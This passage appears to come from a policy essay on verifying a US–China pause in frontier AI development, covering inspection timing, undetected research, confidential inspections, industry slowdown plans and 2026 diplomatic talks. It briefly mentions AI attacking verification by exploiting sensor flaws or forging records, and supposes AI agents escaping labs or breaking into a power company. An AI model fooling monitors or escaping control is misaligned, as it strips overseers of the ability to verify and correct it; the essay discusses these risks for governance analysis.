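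If China cheats at its old speed, it needs 17 months to make up its seven-month deficit and gain a ten-month lead, so the inspections easily pass Washington's test. If the United States cheats, it needs only three more months to reach a ten-month lead, and Beijing would find out three months too late. The same inspections can therefore be adequate for the country that is ahead but not for the one that is behind. Permanent inspectors could satisfy Beijing if they found cheating within a month and officials then needed only two weeks, because the total would fall to two and a half months.

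The example assumes that a cheat progresses at the old speed. A secret project with few chips would be slower, leaving more time. But if a lab had automated enough of its research to progress three times as fast, China would need less than six months, and the inspections would fail Washington's test as well. This is one reason to agree on a halt before AI can do most AI research.

Critics of the MIRI plan think it leaves too little time to respond to a breach, because it lets countries keep their chips. A state that openly broke the agreement could start a large training run quickly. If the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept this danger so that people can keep using existing AI. They rely on strong monitoring and a willingness to act on the findings, though that willingness is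 harder to guarantee in advance.

### Research that leaves no trace

Even if both countries stopped all large training runs and inspectors found no violations, researchers might still be discovering better training methods on a few chips in an office. When the halt ended or broke down, the country with the better methods could build a much stronger model with the same computing power.

Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and no known method can reliably find clusters that small. If past trends continued, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at MIRI's upper limit would match the training of DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. Progress also occasionally comes in jumps.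 The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress.

The danger is smaller than these figures suggest, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable methods show their full benefit only at scale. A secret programme would eventually need a lot of chips to test which of its ideas work at scale. Frontier research also depends on a fairly small number of people, perhaps tens of thousands, whom a government could interview or watch.

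Making the research illegal would deter many researchers. Scher's informal guess is that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, work that would have taken 15 months would take more than 12 years, even at 10 percent. The slowdown would probably be smaller, since a small state-backed team would choose the most promising work and might use AI to do it. Scher points out that AI systems doing research would be easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers. But monitoring a machine raises fewer objections than monitoring a person.

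None of this is decisive for a short halt. Six months of hidden research, even at full effort, would reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about 1.7, and the other country would probably have learned something too. Over a decade, undetected research could make every limit on computing power ineffective.

AI could also attack the monitoring, perhaps by finding flaws in the sensors or fabricating convincing records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that can withstand a highly capable AI adversary. It also lists mechanisms that will be ready in time only if research on them starts early. A government that waits for a crisis before funding that research will have to rely mostly on inspectors and spies.

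### Inspections without giving away the model

An inspector who can see more of what a lab is doing can also steal more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares the problem to asking to inspect the Coca-Cola formula. Two rivals may be happy to share road traffic figures, but neither will reveal its most valued secret to prove it is keeping a promise.

For the United States, the danger is that one dishonest inspector with access to the weights could end the lead that the inspections were supposed to protect. Chinese officials worry that an American team touring their data centres would learn where the chips were, which would help Washington enforce its export controls or, if relations collapsed, choose targets.

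Automating inspections could limit what inspectors learn about a rival's work. A device that experts from both countries had examined could compare a data centre's activity with its declaration and report only whether the two matched. Scher describes a similar use of AI to read a lab's code and report only possible violations, which would keep the lab's methods secret. But inspectors would have to be sure that the lab had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the AI.

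Baker and colleagues would limit inspections to very large amounts of computing power, which would exempt most companies and universities. They also worry that monitoring could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it, especially if the monitoring device could also switch chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

These proposals are promising, but their most useful parts don't yet work well enough for either government to rely on. In the next year or so, a verified halt would mostly depend on power readings, visits to the largest sites, interviews and intelligence. These methods could probably detect a frontier-scale training run at a known data centre. They would be much less reliable at finding a hidden site with 1,000 H100s, which could pass MIRI's upper limit in about a month while using no more electricity than a factory. Such a site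 would still be far too small for a frontier training run today.

### Pacing the frontier together

Most industry proposals ask for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei set out a three-step plan in September 2026. In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, access similar to an employee's so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This will need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

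The third step would change the relative-gains argument most, but it is the least developed. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order. But if the first two came well before the third, China would see American companies coordinating while Washington tightened its chip controls. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a closed group of states will struggle with verification and legitimacy, and that an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI would not stop at the group's borders. Still, if American labs had already accepted evaluators and published limits, American negotiators could ask China to match those specific commitments.

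Embedded evaluators could also provide assurance to China, but METR is an American organisation and Beijing has little reason to trust it. Chinese officials would want evaluators they had helped to choose, which raises the problem of secrets again.

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from a public letter of July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, and concerns AI research that AI systems carry out. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* links the phrase to a request for government support for tools that would help people deliberately control the pace of that research. Amodo, which promotes verification technology, argues that such tools would let both countries slow down without trusting each other naively. Funding research on these tools would be an easy first step, since it doesn't slow any lab and a halt would need the same tools.

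A coordinated slowdown would be easier to win support for than a halt but harder to verify. An inspector can check whether a large training run is under way, but checking that a country has halved its rate of progress would require an agreed measure of progress and access to unreleased models. A cap on computing power or a waiting period between models would be easier to monitor than a limit on progress itself.

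### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the current dialogue dates from September 2026. After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng that month, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in an interview that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He also said in the interview that American labs could slow down "anytime they want to", which left any restraint to the companies.

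Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their Washington summit a few days later. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House describing the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with a separate channel for incidents. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Trump had signalled before the meeting that Washington did not want to slow AI development, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*.

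On 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue's agenda more fully, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Shared testing methods would help a later agreement, because a capability trigger can work only if both sides accept the test.

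*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the friendly meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The main result on AI was an agreement, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't restrict the training of any model, and Bessent said in the interview where he described it that American labs had to keep their lead.

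Bessent and He apparently held no follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to the Free Press Journal, and in early December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was uncertain. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, had reported in July that Washington was cutting back the summit's agenda. Neither president had proposed a slowdown, and the unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January were more pressing subjects for them.

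### Why an alert is not a promise to stop

Even a working incident channel would not assure either country that the other was holding back, because a government could report every accident promptly and still develop AI as fast as before. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

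The channel's main purpose is to stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. The channel is well worth having, but in the payoff example it slightly weakens the case for a halt. Suppose alerts halve the extra risk when both countries race, from ten percentage points to five. *P* rises from 0.325 to about 0.36, and the confidence needed to halt rises from 42 to 47 percent. Racing together is now less dangerous for both countries, so each gives up a little more by stopping.

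The channel could have the opposite effect if it changed what officials believed about the danger. Reports of agents escaping from labs in both countries might raise their estimate of the risk from building from 40 to 50 percent, which would lower the threshold to about 27 percent or a little more. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might begin with limited, nonsensitive technical information, although distrust could hold it back. Incident reports fit that description fairly well.

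Governments could also require action after each alert. Gong Ke, one of the Chinese advisers who rejected a slowdown, wants the two countries to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents they must report. They could then agree that a lab whose agents escape must suspend that line of work for 60 days, and that the other country will suspend similar work if it receives the evidence. Each suspension would be small and easy to describe, and would let each country see whether the other kept its word. Gao Wen supports restricting systems that rewrite their own goals, which suggests that Beijing might accept a narrow rule like this well before a general halt.
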